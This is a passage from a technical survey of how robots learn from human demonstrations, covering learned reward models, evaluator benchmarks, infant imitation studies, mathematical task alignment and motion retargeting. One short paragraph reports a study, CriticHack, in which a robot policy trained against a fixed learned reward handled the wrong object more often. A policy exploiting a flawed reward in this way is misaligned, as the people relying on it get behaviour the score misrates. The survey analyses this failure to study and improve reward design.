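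The researchers gave the network no labels matching human frames to robot frames. But the training data included about 20 minutes of robot arms handling cups, alongside 40 minutes of people, and the researchers found this robot footage important for matching human and robot pouring. The reward also depends on the robot pouring at the same pace as the human, so a robot that poured perfectly but slowly would score badly.

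Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, removed the need for equal pace. They train an encoder $\phi$ on videos of different bodies doing the same task, using a method called temporal cycle-consistency. The method takes the embedding $v_i^t$ of frame $t$ in one video and looks for its closest match in another. So that training can adjust the match gradually, it uses a weighted average of all the frames there:

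$$\tilde v = \sum_k \alpha_k v_j^k, \qquad \alpha_k \propto e^{-\|v_i^t - v_j^k\|^2}.$$

It then looks for the frames of the first video that are closest to $\tilde v$ and penalises any failure to return to the starting point:

$$L = \Big(\sum_k \beta_k k - t\Big)^2, \qquad \beta_k \propto e^{-\|\tilde v - v_i^k\|^2}.$$

The loss is large if an early frame of a person's video is matched to a robot frame that is then matched back to a late frame of the same video. Training gradually brings together frames from the same stage of the task.

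The final frames of all the demonstrations have an average embedding $g$, which serves as the goal. The reward in state $s$ is

$$r(s) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\|\phi(s)-g\|^2 ,$$

with $\kappa$ set to the average distance between the first frames and the goal. A robot thus earns more as the scene comes to look, in the embedding, like a finished task. It needs no reference video to keep pace with.

Zakka and colleagues tested this with four simulated bodies that push three objects into a zone. A long stick can sweep up all three at once, while a gripper often has to move them one at a time and takes over twice as long on average. When the encoder was trained on three of the bodies, the fourth learned the task faster with the resulting reward than with the other learned rewards. One of those came from the single-camera version of a time-contrastive network, which is weaker than the multi-camera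 version. In another test, a simulated robot arm learned to push an object using a reward from an encoder trained on real human video. It needed fewer attempts to learn than with an earlier method that required people to pair human and robot frames. The experiments did not include a real robot.

The cycle loss alone does not determine the right match, though Zakka and colleagues do not make this point. Suppose the encoder matched stick videos to gripper videos in reverse, giving the first frame of every stick video the same embedding as the last frame of every gripper video, and so on. Each frame would still lead back to itself, so the loss would be close to zero, but the "goal" would average one body's finish with the other's start. In practice this does not happen, because three objects inside the zone look much the same whichever body pushed them there.

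XIRL also learns only from successful demonstrations. To address this weakness, *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) studied demonstrations that do not always complete the task.

### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

These three methods trained a separate network for each task. Newer systems usually start from a vision-language model trained on huge numbers of images and texts, and a single model then scores many tasks. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 such methods.

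*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), one of the largest efforts of this kind, trains a reward model on more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. The training loss has three parts. The first trains the model to predict progress at each frame, defined as $t/T$ for frame $t$ of a successful video of length $T$. The second trains it to predict whether the task is complete. The third trains it to pick which of two videos shows the task done better, so it can learn from failures that nobody has scored. Some of the worse videos are real failures, some show a different task from the one in the instruction, and some are successes with a section played backwards.

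Robometer relies on videos of many bodies doing similar things, whereas the method of Stadie and colleagues uses a domain classifier to remove information about the body. Robometer's user also types the goal as an instruction, so the model does not have to infer what the demonstrator wanted. The videos only teach it to recognize progress towards such an instruction.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues report that robots trained using their model succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those trained using the best alternative in each kind of test. These are large gains, but they do not show how much the human videos contributed.

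Other recent systems use human video more directly.

- *Large Reward Models* (2026) takes eleven evenly spaced frames from each recording and labels them from 0 to 1 in order. Two of its 24 sources are egocentric human video.
- *TimeRewarder* (2025) learns how far apart in time two frames are, and human demonstrations can help it. It has trouble with tasks that involve a lot of back-and-forth movement, such as scrubbing would be.
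- *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) criticises rewards based on time. Its model learns from egocentric video how points in the scene usually move next, and rewards the robot when objects move as predicted. The robot starts from ten demonstrations on its own body, and the results match or beat earlier methods.

Wang and colleagues describe other variants, including one that learns to tell whether two videos show the same task and another that rebuilds the scene in a simulator and rewards the robot for moving objects along the demonstrated paths.

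Treating time as progress needs no human labels, but it trains a model to predict improvement. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots that sometimes dropped things or undid their own work. The table gives some of their results, including those for two general-purpose models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which received each video's frames in order. A "setback" is a moment when the true state of the task gets worse.

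| Evaluator | Correlation with elapsed time in successful videos | Agreement with the true final ranking | Setbacks detected | Setback reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clock that ignores the video | 1.00 | 0 | 0% | None made |
| RoboReward (4B) | 0.81 | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |
| Robometer (4B) | 0.83 | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| Flora-Rewarder (27B) | 0.92 | 0.57 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |
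| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 24% | 70% |

The clock scores highest on the first measure, which many papers use, although it uses no information about the task. In the final-ranking column, the best evaluators identify the most complete of several attempts in at least three quarters of cases, which is good enough for choosing training data. Every evaluator is weak in the setback columns, which matter more when a robot learns from the score moment by moment.

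Errors in which the robot puts an object in the wrong place are especially hard to detect. The specialised evaluators detected at most half of them, because a smooth placement looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the destination against the instruction. A robot sorting eggs by colour could earn a high score for smoothly placing a brown egg in the carton for white eggs. None of the evaluators could report that the camera had missed the decisive moment.

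*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tests models on the simpler question of whether a robot succeeded, using 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. Guessing would score 0.50, and the best of 13 models scored 0.77. On assembly tasks where success depends on contact, such as whether a peg is fully in its hole, no model exceeded 0.60. When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to report success, and more reasoning did not help. The models tested included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o but none of the newest models in the table above, so the overall score may be out of date, although newer models will also be limited when the camera can't see whether two parts touch.

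Specialised training does not reliably transfer. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that its larger model beat 21 others on its own benchmark, but the same model scored 0.62 when Navasardyan and colleagues tested it, below most of the general-purpose models they tried.

### The argument for ignoring the body

All these methods depend on some version of the following argument.

1. The demonstrator's goal is a condition of the scene, such as sorted eggs, that agents with different bodies can bring about.
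2. Training can remove what reveals the body and leave the evidence for that condition.
3. Whatever then separates successes from failures in the demonstrator's recordings is the condition the demonstrator wanted.
4. The same features mean the same thing in the robot's recordings.
5. A robot that earns a high score has therefore achieved the demonstrator's goal.

The claim about removal is reasonably well supported when success is visible in objects. Zakka and colleagues' encoder worked for a body it had never seen, even though different bodies did the task in quite different ways. The pendulum is a counterexample, because removing the camera angle also removed information needed for the reward.

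A reward that separates successes from failures may still miss the goal, because what it learns depends on which failures the data contain. If every failed demonstration ends with a broken egg, a feature for unbroken eggs separates the two groups perfectly, and the reward ignores colour even if the task depends on it. Training on wrong tasks, as Robometer does, helps. But Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that an evaluator can reject only the kinds of failure its negative examples cover, unless it checks the result against the instruction.

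Training a robot to maximise a learned reward also pushes it towards behaviour that the reward scores wrongly. In one cited experiment, *CriticHack*, training against a fixed learned reward raised both the success rate and the number of times the robot handled the wrong object. A reward that correctly ranks recordings of people can therefore still be a bad one for training a robot by trial and error.

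Hiding the environment also does not guarantee that a feature means the same thing for the demonstrator and the robot. Suppose each succeeds in half of its recordings, and a feature is on when the demonstrator succeeds and when the robot fails. The feature is on in half of each set of recordings, so it does not help a domain classifier tell the two sets apart. This reversal is unlikely when objects look alike in both sets, but the training objective does not rule it out.

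### When the body is part of the goal

The first premise fails for some ordinary tasks, such as dancing, and better training would not fix this. Unlike sorting eggs, dancing leaves no lasting result that a reward could measure. If a feature extractor removed all information about the dancer's body, the remaining features would describe an empty floor. For such tasks, the designer has to choose an error measure that includes posture.

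Invariance to a body's appearance is different from invariance to its posture. Sermanet and colleagues also used their embedding to capture posture. They trained a network on people and a robot moving at random, then taught it to predict the robot's joint angles from pictures of the robot. Given a picture of a person, the same network produced a robot pose. Its average joint error was 32.1%, against 42.4% for random poses and 33.4% for a network trained on people's attempts to copy the robot. They caution that different people copied the robot differently, so there was no single correct answer to measure against. Still, the method kept some information about posture while ignoring appearance, which is roughly what a robot needs to copy a person's dance.

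Sharma, Pathak and Gupta (2019), in *Third-Person Visual Imitation Learning via Decoupled Hierarchical Controller*, keep information about posture in another way. One network uses video of a person to generate a picture of what the robot should see next, and another finds joint angles that will produce that view. The picture can include the robot's arms, so it can show how the robot should hold an object as well as where the object should go. But the training data paired human demonstrations with robot demonstrations of the same task, so people had already decided which robot behaviour matched which human behaviour.

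In a handshake, the relevant object is another person's body. The hands must meet, and the grip must be firm without hurting. A robot could match the visible final position and still crush someone's fingers. The reward must depend on the partner's hand and the force on it, even if it ignores whether the hand gripping it is flesh or rubber.

It is harder to tell whether a grip that spares the wrist is part of the task. Suppose a woman lifts a heavy pan with both hands and keeps her wrists straight. If she does so because one wrist hurts, a robot learning to move pans can ignore the grip. If she is a physiotherapist demonstrating how to lift safely, the straight wrists are what she is teaching. The two videos could be identical from the shoulders down. A reward that discards the body is right only in the first case, and one that preserves posture is right only in the second.

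The way a task is done can matter even when the body doing it does not. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three reward models with people's rankings of robot attempts. The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for using tools, compared with 50% for guessing. In one of their own videos, a robot was told to lift a lid without hitting the bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave the attempt high scores. Tian and colleagues blame the shortage of recorded failures, and found that showing one model videos of real failures brought its scores closer to people's. More recorded failures would help with the lid, because the instruction mentioned the bowl, but they would not reveal why the woman kept her wrists straight.

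### How children interpret failed and awkward actions

People often infer such reasons from what the demonstrator could and could not do. Experiments provide some evidence that young children do this too, although psychologists dispute what the results mean.

Andrew Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, showed 18-month-olds an adult who tried and failed to do something. In one case, the adult pulled at the ends of a toy dumbbell, but a hand slipped off each time, so the children never saw it come apart. When the children got the objects, they completed the intended actions about as often as children who had seen the adult succeed, and much more often than children who had seen neither the attempt nor the success. XIRL would fail here because it takes the last frame of each video as the goal, and the last frame shows the dumbbell still in one piece.

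In a second experiment, a mechanical device with pincers made similar slipping movements. About 60% of the children who had watched a person pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with about 10% of those who had watched the device. Meltzoff concluded that the children attributed a goal to the person but not to the device.

A simpler possibility is that the adult's failed attempts drew children's attention to the parts of the toy that mattered, and the children worked out the rest from the toy itself. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) tested this with other displays that gave children information about the objects without showing a failed attempt, and children who saw these also produced the completed actions. These results weaken the claim that children must have read the adult's intention, at least for toys with an obvious use.

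György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király (2002), in *Rational Imitation in Preverbal Infants*, instead varied whether the demonstrator's hands were free. A woman switched on a light by touching it with her forehead in front of 14-month-olds. In one condition her hands lay free on the table, and in the other she said she was cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen free hands used their own foreheads, compared with 21% of those who had seen occupied hands. The researchers proposed that the infants assumed a woman with free hands must have had some reason to use her head, while a woman holding a blanket had no better option.

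A short original calculation expresses this reasoning, with invented probabilities. Suppose an observer starts with a 20% belief that touching the light with the head is part of the goal, and an 80% belief that the woman just wants the light on. In the first case she will certainly use her head. In the second she will do so with probability $u$, which depends on her hands. After seeing her use her head, the observer should believe that the head matters with probability

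$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8u}.$$

If her hands are free, $u$ might be 0.05, and the answer is 83%. If they are holding a blanket, $u$ might be 0.9, and the answer is 22%. An observer who cannot tell whether her hands are free, and who thinks both cases equally likely, has to use the average, 0.475. That gives 34% in both cases, which is too low when her hands are free and too high when they are holding a blanket.

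Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006) found a similar pattern in 12-month-olds. An adult put a toy dog into a house through the chimney, and infants copied this route more often when the door had been open than when it had been locked.

Later work challenged the explanation of the forehead experiment. Paulus, Hunnius and colleagues (2011) argued that infants copy the head touch when they can match it to a movement of their own. To lean forward, an infant has to support itself with its hands on the table, as the woman with free hands did. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) proposed that the blanket distracted the infants. When they changed how noticeable the surroundings were, the results were the opposite of what rational imitation predicts. Király, Csibra and Gergely (2013) replied with a revised account, in which infants are selective about copying an odd method only when an adult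 is evidently teaching them.

The forehead experiment is therefore weak evidence that 14-month-olds reason about constraints. Adults routinely make the distinction, though, so it does not depend on the infant result. If they saw someone with an armful of shopping push a door open with a hip, few would conclude that doors should be opened that way.

A robot would therefore do better to use the woman's body and its limits to infer her goal, and only then work out what that goal requires of its own body. A feature extractor that removes the demonstrator's body at the start also removes the blanket, the armful of shopping and any splint on her wrist, so the robot loses the evidence for what she wanted. Inferring the goal from this evidence requires a model of what she could have done instead, which none of the reward models above learns explicitly.

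## When the structure of two tasks is enough to match them

Reward models such as XIRL's work because human and robot recordings have something visible in common, usually the objects. Sometimes the two datasets have no such overlap. For example, one might list a person's joint angles and the other a robot's motor positions, with no examples of which states correspond. The structure of the two tasks could still determine the correspondence if only one way of matching the states preserves that structure. Two papers make this idea precise, one by comparing where actions lead and the other by comparing distances between states. When a task has a symmetry, both methods allow several matches, and the robot needs more information to choose between them.

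### Tasks that can be aligned

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning*, compare only the parts of each task that optimal behaviour uses. They define $O(s,a)$ to be 1 if some optimal policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. Let $x$ be the imitator's decision process and $y$ the demonstrator's. A *reduction* from $x$ to $y$ is a pair of maps, $\phi$ between states and $\psi$ between actions, that meets three conditions.

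- If $O_y(\phi(s),\psi(a))=1$, then $O_x(s,a)=1$. Anything that translates into optimal behaviour for the demonstrator is optimal for the imitator.
- Every state and action in the demonstrator's optimal behaviour has at least one counterpart on the imitator's side.
- $\phi(P_x(s,a)) = P_y(\phi(s),\psi(a))$ whenever the translated pair is optimal, where $P$ gives the next state. Acting and then translating leads to the same state as translating and then acting.

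The last condition is essentially Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's rule for a correspondence. The other two connect it to success at the task. A reduction may also merge states. For example, if a robot packs eggs with one arm while the other hangs idle, states that differ only in the idle arm's position can all map to one state of the demonstrator.

Two processes are *alignable* if a reduction exists in either direction. A task that requires joints only a person has may allow no reduction, but Kim and colleagues point out that the robot could not imitate such a task anyway.

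A robot with a reduction can act through it:

$$\hat\pi_x = g\circ\pi_y\circ\phi .$$

The learner translates its own state into one of the demonstrator's, looks up what the demonstrator would do there, and uses $g$ to translate that action back. Kim and colleagues prove that this policy is optimal if the demonstrator's policy $\pi_y$ is optimal and $g$ reverses $\psi$. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, no randomness in the dynamics, and that every policy eventually gets from any state to any other. They consider these assumptions weak because physics is largely deterministic and behaviours such as walking fit them. Packing eggs fits less well because no action can return a broken egg to its unbroken state.

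To find the maps, they train neural networks $f$ (in the role of $\phi$) and $g$ on

$$\min_{f,g}\; -J(\hat\pi_x) + \lambda\, d\big(\sigma^{x\to y},\ \sigma^{y}\big).$$

Here $J$ measures how well the robot performs with the translated policy. The distribution $\sigma^y$ describes the demonstrator's transitions (state, action and next state), and $\sigma^{x\to y}$ describes the robot's transitions after translation. The distance $d$ comes from classifiers trained to distinguish the two distributions. By a second theorem, under the same assumptions, any maps that fully achieve both aims form a reduction if the demonstrator's policy uses every optimal action and $g$ never maps two actions to the same one.

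The robot has no reward function, so the system evaluates $J$ using demonstrations in the robot's own body. It therefore needs recordings of the same tasks from both the demonstrator and the robot. Someone has to specify which tasks match, but doesn't have to pair individual states.

In simulation, Kim and colleagues compared the learned state maps with the correct ones. The average error was 0.057 between two pendulums, 0.178 between a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, and 0.092 between two views of a robot arm. The best alternatives had errors of 0.72, 1.62 and 5.12, respectively. Several alternatives paired frames by time, which worked badly because some recordings were twice as long as others and started from different positions. The system also found sensible maps between simulated snakes with three and four links, which probably do not meet the conditions exactly. It matched the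 shorter snake's two joints to two adjacent joints of the longer one and kept the rhythm of their movement.

The second theorem guarantees that every solution is a reduction, but not that there is only one. This does no harm on the training tasks, since every reduction produces an optimal policy, but it can matter on a new task. Suppose the carton stands in the middle of the counter during training and the learned map swaps left and right. The robot will still pack eggs perfectly. If the person then demonstrates moving eggs to a carton at the left end, the robot will carry them to the right end.

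### Comparing distances within each body

Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, use no demonstrations from the robot. There is no meaningful distance between a joint angle and a motor position, but the distances between states within one data set can be compared with those within the other. If two of the demonstrator's states are far apart, the robot states matched to them should be far apart too.

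The Gromov-Wasserstein distance measures how well this can work. Let $d_E$ be the distance between the demonstrator's state-action pairs $z$, and $d_A$ the distance between the imitator's pairs $w$. A *coupling* $u$ specifies how much of the weight at each $z$ goes to each $w$, where the weight is the discounted frequency with which a policy visits the pair. The distance is the square root of

$$\min_u \sum_{z,z',w,w'} \big|d_E(z,z') - d_A(w,w')\big|^2\, u_{z,w}\,u_{z',w'} .$$

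This example is an original calculation that uses only positions. A person carries an egg from a bowl (A) to a kitchen scale (B) one metre away, then to a carton (C) two metres further along the same counter. A robot stops at P, Q and R, which have the same spacing in its own coordinates. Each stop has a weight of one third.

| Matching | A–B compared with | B–C compared with | A–C compared with | Cost |
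|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–P, B–Q, C–R | 1 m and 1 m | 2 m and 2 m | 3 m and 3 m | 0 |
| A–R, B–Q, C–P | 1 m and 2 m | 2 m and 1 m | 3 m and 3 m | 4/9 |
| A–P, B–R, C–Q | 1 m and 3 m | 2 m and 2 m | 3 m and 1 m | 16/9 |

In the second row, two of the three comparisons are off by one metre. The sum counts each comparison in both orders, with a weight of $\tfrac13\times\tfrac13$, so the cost is $2(1+1+0)/9$. Only the first matching has zero cost, so the distances alone are enough to identify it.

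If the scale is instead halfway along the counter on both sides, A–B and B–C are both 1.5 metres, and the first two matchings both cost zero. The distances therefore can't identify which end is the bowl. Splitting the weight evenly between the two matchings doesn't help, because that coupling costs 2, while either matching alone reaches the minimum of zero.

Size also matters. If the robot did the original task perfectly on a counter half as long, the correct matching would carry a penalty of 7/9, and training would push the robot to spread out its movements.

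Fickinger and colleagues turn the distance into a reward by giving each of the robot's steps minus its share of the total cost, then train the robot by trial and error. Their main theorem supposes that there are *isometries*, meaning one-to-one maps that preserve distances, $\phi$ between the two state spaces and $\psi$ between the two action spaces, such that

$$R_E(s,a)=R_A(\phi(s),\psi(a)),$$
$$P_E(s'\mid s,a)=P_A(\phi(s')\mid\phi(s),\psi(a)),$$
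$$p_E(s)=p_A(\phi(s)).$$

If the two tasks' rewards, dynamics and starting states all correspond and the demonstrator is optimal, any policy that minimises the Gromov-Wasserstein distance to the demonstrator's policy is isometric to an optimal policy for the imitator. The proof translates the demonstrator's policy through $\phi$ and $\psi$, which gives an optimal policy at distance zero. Any other minimiser must also be at distance zero, so it has the same internal distances. But the minimisation never uses the imitator's reward, so a policy can have the same internal distances as an optimal one and still fail at the task.

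### What "up to an isometry" permits

On a flat surface, isometries are rotations, shifts and reflections. In one test, Fickinger and colleagues reflected a maze and gave the imitator a single demonstration from the original, without any information about the reflection. The imitator learned to reach the goal. The ambiguity about orientation was harmless because, in this maze, any policy isometric to an optimal one is also optimal. A route with the right distances but the wrong orientation would run into a wall.

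Matching distances would not be enough in a T-shaped maze with two arms of equal length. If only the left arm leads to the goal, turning right produces the same distances as turning left but fails.

The harmful case occurred in their own experiments. They trained a simulated two-legged walker to imitate a simulated running cheetah, and the walker moved either forwards or backwards depending on the random seed. The two gaits match the cheetah's distances about equally well, but only one earns reward. Opening a jar is a similar case, because the mirror image of loosening a lid is tightening it.

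Like methods that match only how often each state occurs, the distance ignores the order of events. In the egg example, a robot that moved eggs from the carton back to the bowl would score the same as one that packed them, even with the scale off centre. Fickinger and colleagues suggest measures that account for time as future work.

A symmetry is useful when the designer knows about it. *MIRROR* (2026) defines a symmetry as a transformation that leaves the distribution of a robot's transitions unchanged. A designer specifies a family of transformations, and the system learns from recordings how they act on images and motor commands. Behavioural cloning that used these symmetries succeeded more often than the standard version on all four simulated tasks. But a method that matches two robots by their transitions alone cannot distinguish a correct map from the same map with a symmetry applied,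 because the transitions look the same under both.

### What breaks a tie

One known pair of states can be enough to identify the correct matching, if only that matching includes the pair. With the scale in the middle, pairing the bowl with P rules out the reversed matching, but pairing the scale with Q doesn't help because both matchings include that pair.

Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, prove a general version of this for translating between two kinds of data, such as images in two styles. If the data $x$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$, the mirror map $m(x)=2\mu-x$ leaves the curve unchanged. Applying $m$ and then the correct translation $g^*$ therefore reproduces the target distribution just as well as $g^*$ alone. They prove that one correctly paired example, drawn at random, excludes every wrong map with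 probability one. The example has to be random for the same reason that the scale was useless. The mirror map leaves only the mean in place, so an example at the mean could not exclude it, but a random example almost never lands there.

The theorem also requires the true map to be smooth, invertible and sparse, and the learner to choose the sparsest map that fits. A map is sparse, roughly, if for every input there is a group of outputs that all depend on that input and share no other. In a test on two-dimensional points, adding one pair cut the error from 0.83 to 0.17. Turning outlines into rotated pictures of shoes took ten pairs. Shrestha and colleagues attribute this to imperfect training and to assumptions that hold only approximately.

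The paper includes no tests on robots, and an arm can easily break the sparsity condition. Suppose one data set lists joint angles and the other lists the positions of the elbow, wrist and fingertips. Every position that depends on the elbow's angle also depends on the shoulder's, so no group of positions singles out the elbow's angle.

A shared object can link two sets of recordings in place of paired examples. Some of Kim and colleagues' arms reached for targets, and the state map left the target's coordinates unchanged, so a given location meant the same target in both sets. This probably helped with their hardest change of viewpoint, a 180-degree turn that moved a joint from (1, 1) to (−1, −1). Their system learned to trace letters from the turned view. The original third-person method of Stadie and colleagues, which has no such task set, handled a 30-degree change but failed at the 180-degree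 turn.

Solving related tasks in both bodies can narrow the choice further, since a map has to work for all of them. Kim and colleagues say that more tasks are likely to leave fewer joint solutions, but an added task helps only if it rules out a map that the earlier tasks allowed. For example, a square table with corners A, B, C and D in order has eight symmetries, four rotations and four reflections. If both agents carry an egg to corner A, two symmetries remain possible, which are leaving the table as it is and reflecting it across the diagonal from A to C. A second task that ends at C rules out neither, because both keep C in place. A task that ends at B rules out the reflection, which swaps B and D, and so leaves only the correct map.

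*Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) applies the same principle to image translation by matching several subsets of the data at once. Random movement can serve as an extra shared task. *Domain-Invariant Per-Frame Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Imitation Learning with Visual Observations* (2025) uses recordings of random behaviour from both domains to learn how they differ.

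The order of events distinguishes packing from unpacking. *BATCH* (2026) pairs human and robot recordings of the same task by comparing learned features of their frames. It matches them with dynamic time warping, which can stretch or compress a recording but cannot reverse it. The order of events would not determine which way a walker should face, since walking backwards also happens in order.

### Using the reward when tasks match only roughly

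The task reward can distinguish forwards from backwards. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Policy Optimization via Bellman Consistency and Hybrid Critics*, start with a trained source robot and its value function $Q$, which estimates the total future reward of each action. They choose maps $\phi$ and $\psi$ from the target robot to the source robot that reduce the error

$$\big|\,Q(\phi(s),\psi(a)) - r(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,Q(\phi(s'),\psi(a'))\,\big| .$$

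The error is small if the source robot's predictions, translated through the maps, agree with the rewards the target robot gets. In the egg example, suppose the reward is 1 at the carton and 0 at the other two stops, and ignore future rewards by setting $\gamma=0$. The correct map has no error. The reversed map predicts a reward at the bowl and none at the carton, so it is wrong by 1 at two of the three stops.

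Chen and colleagues tried this on a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to run forwards and now had to run backwards. Because the robot's body is symmetric from front to back, a map that swaps front and back makes the old skill fully reusable, and the old value function kept a high weight in training. When they used a fixed map that did not swap front and back, the old value function favoured running in the wrong direction, and the system reduced its weight.

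The target robot also learns its own value function, and the system relies more on whichever function has the smaller error, so the method can tolerate tasks that match only approximately. Chen and colleagues prove that the average shortfall from optimal reward is at most a term that shrinks with training plus a constant times the weighted average of the two errors. This bound holds even if no perfect map between the tasks exists. However, the constant is at least $2/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is two million for a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99, so we can conclude little from it about any particular robot. The experiments provide better evidence. On five tasks, the method needed 44% to 73% as many steps as ordinary reinforcement learning to reach a set score, though training took about twice as long.

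A robot that already has the reward function could learn the task alone, so here the other robot's experience only saves time. *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (Chu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reward with one labelled expert demonstration in the target body and a larger set of mostly random recordings. A classifier trained on these supplies a substitute reward, which guides the choice of maps. The table gives average scores on the paper's simulated tasks (higher is better).

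| Task | Both bodies' data | Target body's data only | Fickinger and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,290 | 2,534 | 10 |
| Ant | 3,673 | 3,922 | −2,892 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,171 | −2 | −801 |
| Block lifting | 38.5 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Door opening | 139.5 | 58.1 | 34.5 |
| Table wiping | 19.7 | 13.9 | 0.0 |

Data from the other body raised the average on four tasks and lowered it slightly on two. The HalfCheetah result varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 2,659), and the gain on table wiping was small compared with the variation.

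Chu and colleagues suspect that Fickinger and colleagues' method did badly because it can learn only up to an isometry. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If mirror-image solutions were the main problem, some of the five runs on Ant should have found the correct solution and scored well, but their scores had a standard deviation of only 17. Chu and colleagues also had to adapt the method, which was designed for a robot that practises as it learns, to fixed recordings, most of them random. That change may account for much of the failure.

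When only appearance changes, *State-Conditional Adversarial Learning* (2025) proves a simpler bound on a policy's imitation error in the new setting. The bound depends on the policy's error in the old setting and on how poorly the learned visual features of the two settings align.

Recent systems that combine human and robot data still include some matched recordings. *AtomEgo* (2026) uses optimal transport to align the two kinds of data, but only on a small pool in which people and robots performed the same tasks. Most of its human and robot data have no meaningful counterpart in the other set, so random samples would rarely contain a usable match.

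*UMI-Bridge* (2026) measured how much paired clips contribute. It aligns egocentric human video with recordings made with a handheld robot gripper, and tests whether a clip from one source can retrieve its partner from the other among the top five results. Removing the training on paired clips lowered the retrieval score from 0.448 to 0.328, even though the system still had a shared network and labelled actions for the gripper.

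## Turning human motion into robot motion

A learner that infers a correspondence from the structure of two tasks may find a mirror image of the right one. Engineers usually avoid this by specifying the correspondence themselves. The most direct way is retargeting, which converts recorded human motion into motion that a particular robot can perform.

### Fitting one hand to another

For a robot hand with fingers, a typical program picks a few vectors on the human hand, such as those from the palm to each fingertip and from the tip of the thumb to the other fingertips. It then looks for robot joint angles that reproduce them. Let $h_i$ be the human vectors in one video frame, $v_i(q)$ the robot's vectors when its joints have the angles $q$, and $\alpha$ the ratio of the two hands' sizes. The program solves

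$$\min_q\ \sum_i w_i\,\|v_i(q)-\alpha h_i\|^2+\lambda\|q-q_{\text{prev}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad q_{\min}\le q\le q_{\max}.$$

The weights $w_i$ set how much each vector matters. The second term penalizes jumps from the previous frame's angles, and the limits keep each joint within its range of motion.

Because the program matches vectors rather than joint angles, the two hands can have different numbers of joints. When a person's thumb and index finger touch, the vector between their tips is zero and stays zero after scaling, so the robot's fingertips should touch too. But if the robot's hand is 20% larger and the person is holding an egg 45 mm wide, the formula gives a gap of 54 mm, and the robot doesn't touch the egg. The designer would do better to scale only the palm vectors and not the ones between fingertips.

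A gripper with two jaws needs only a position, an orientation and an opening, but the designer still has to decide which part of the hand they come from. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *EasyMimic*, take the position from a point midway between a joint of the thumb and the index finger's knuckle. They consider the wrist too far from the object, and the fingertips too unsteady because they move relative to each other. The opening comes from the distance $d$ between the tips of the thumb and index finger:

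$$g=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{d-d_{\min}}{d_{\max}-d_{\min}},\,0,\,1\right),$$

where 0 means closed and 1 fully open.

Other teams map the hand to the robot differently. *HumanEgo* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the midpoint between the tips of the thumb and index finger. *LIDEA* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds the gripper position and opening that best align the tips of the jaws with the fingertips. Kareer and colleagues use a frame that spans the palm, middle finger and ring finger.

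The robot's motion can differ greatly depending on which part of the hand it copies. Suppose a person keeps a fingertip on a button and tilts the hand through 90 degrees, with the middle of the palm 10 cm from the fingertip. A gripper that copies the fingertip's path stays on the button, while one that copies the palm's path swings through an arc of about 16 cm.

### When the robot's arm is too short

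The arm in *EasyMimic* reaches 40 cm. Suppose a person with a 70 cm reach picks up an egg 60 cm in front of the shoulder, and the robot then takes the person's place. The comparison below is an original calculation.

| Rule | Distance the gripper must reach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the hand's position | 60 cm | The arm stops at 40 cm, 20 cm short of the egg |
| Scale the motion by 40/70 | 34 cm | The arm completes the motion but closes 26 cm short of the egg |
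| Move the robot 25 cm closer and copy the hand's position relative to the egg | 35 cm | The gripper reaches the egg |

The scaled motion looks most like the person's but ends furthest from the egg. It would suit a dance or a wave, where the robot doesn't have to touch anything. In *Tokens of Motion*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use arm-length scaling to make human and humanoid movements comparable, but they caution that the robot may still be unable to reach the aligned positions.

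### Copying a whole body

For a humanoid robot, a retargeting program matches key points such as the hands, elbows, knees, feet and head. If $b_k$ is the position of one of the person's key points relative to the pelvis, $p_k(q)$ is the robot's, and $s_k$ is a scale factor for that limb, a typical program solves

$$\min_q\ \sum_k w_k\,\|p_k(q)-s_k b_k\|^2$$

within the joint limits. This gives a series of poses but not a way to hold them. A pose in which a person balances can topple a robot whose weight sits higher, and nothing in the formula depends on weight.

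Engineers therefore train a controller in a physics simulator by trial and error. The controller sends motor commands and earns a reward for staying close to the retargeted positions $\hat p_{k,t}$, for example

$$r_t=\exp\Big(-c\sum_k\|p_{k,t}-\hat p_{k,t}\|^2\Big).$$

An attempt ends if the robot falls, so the controller learns to deviate from a pose when copying it exactly would make the robot lose its balance. Training with varied friction and body weights makes the controller more likely to work outside the simulator.

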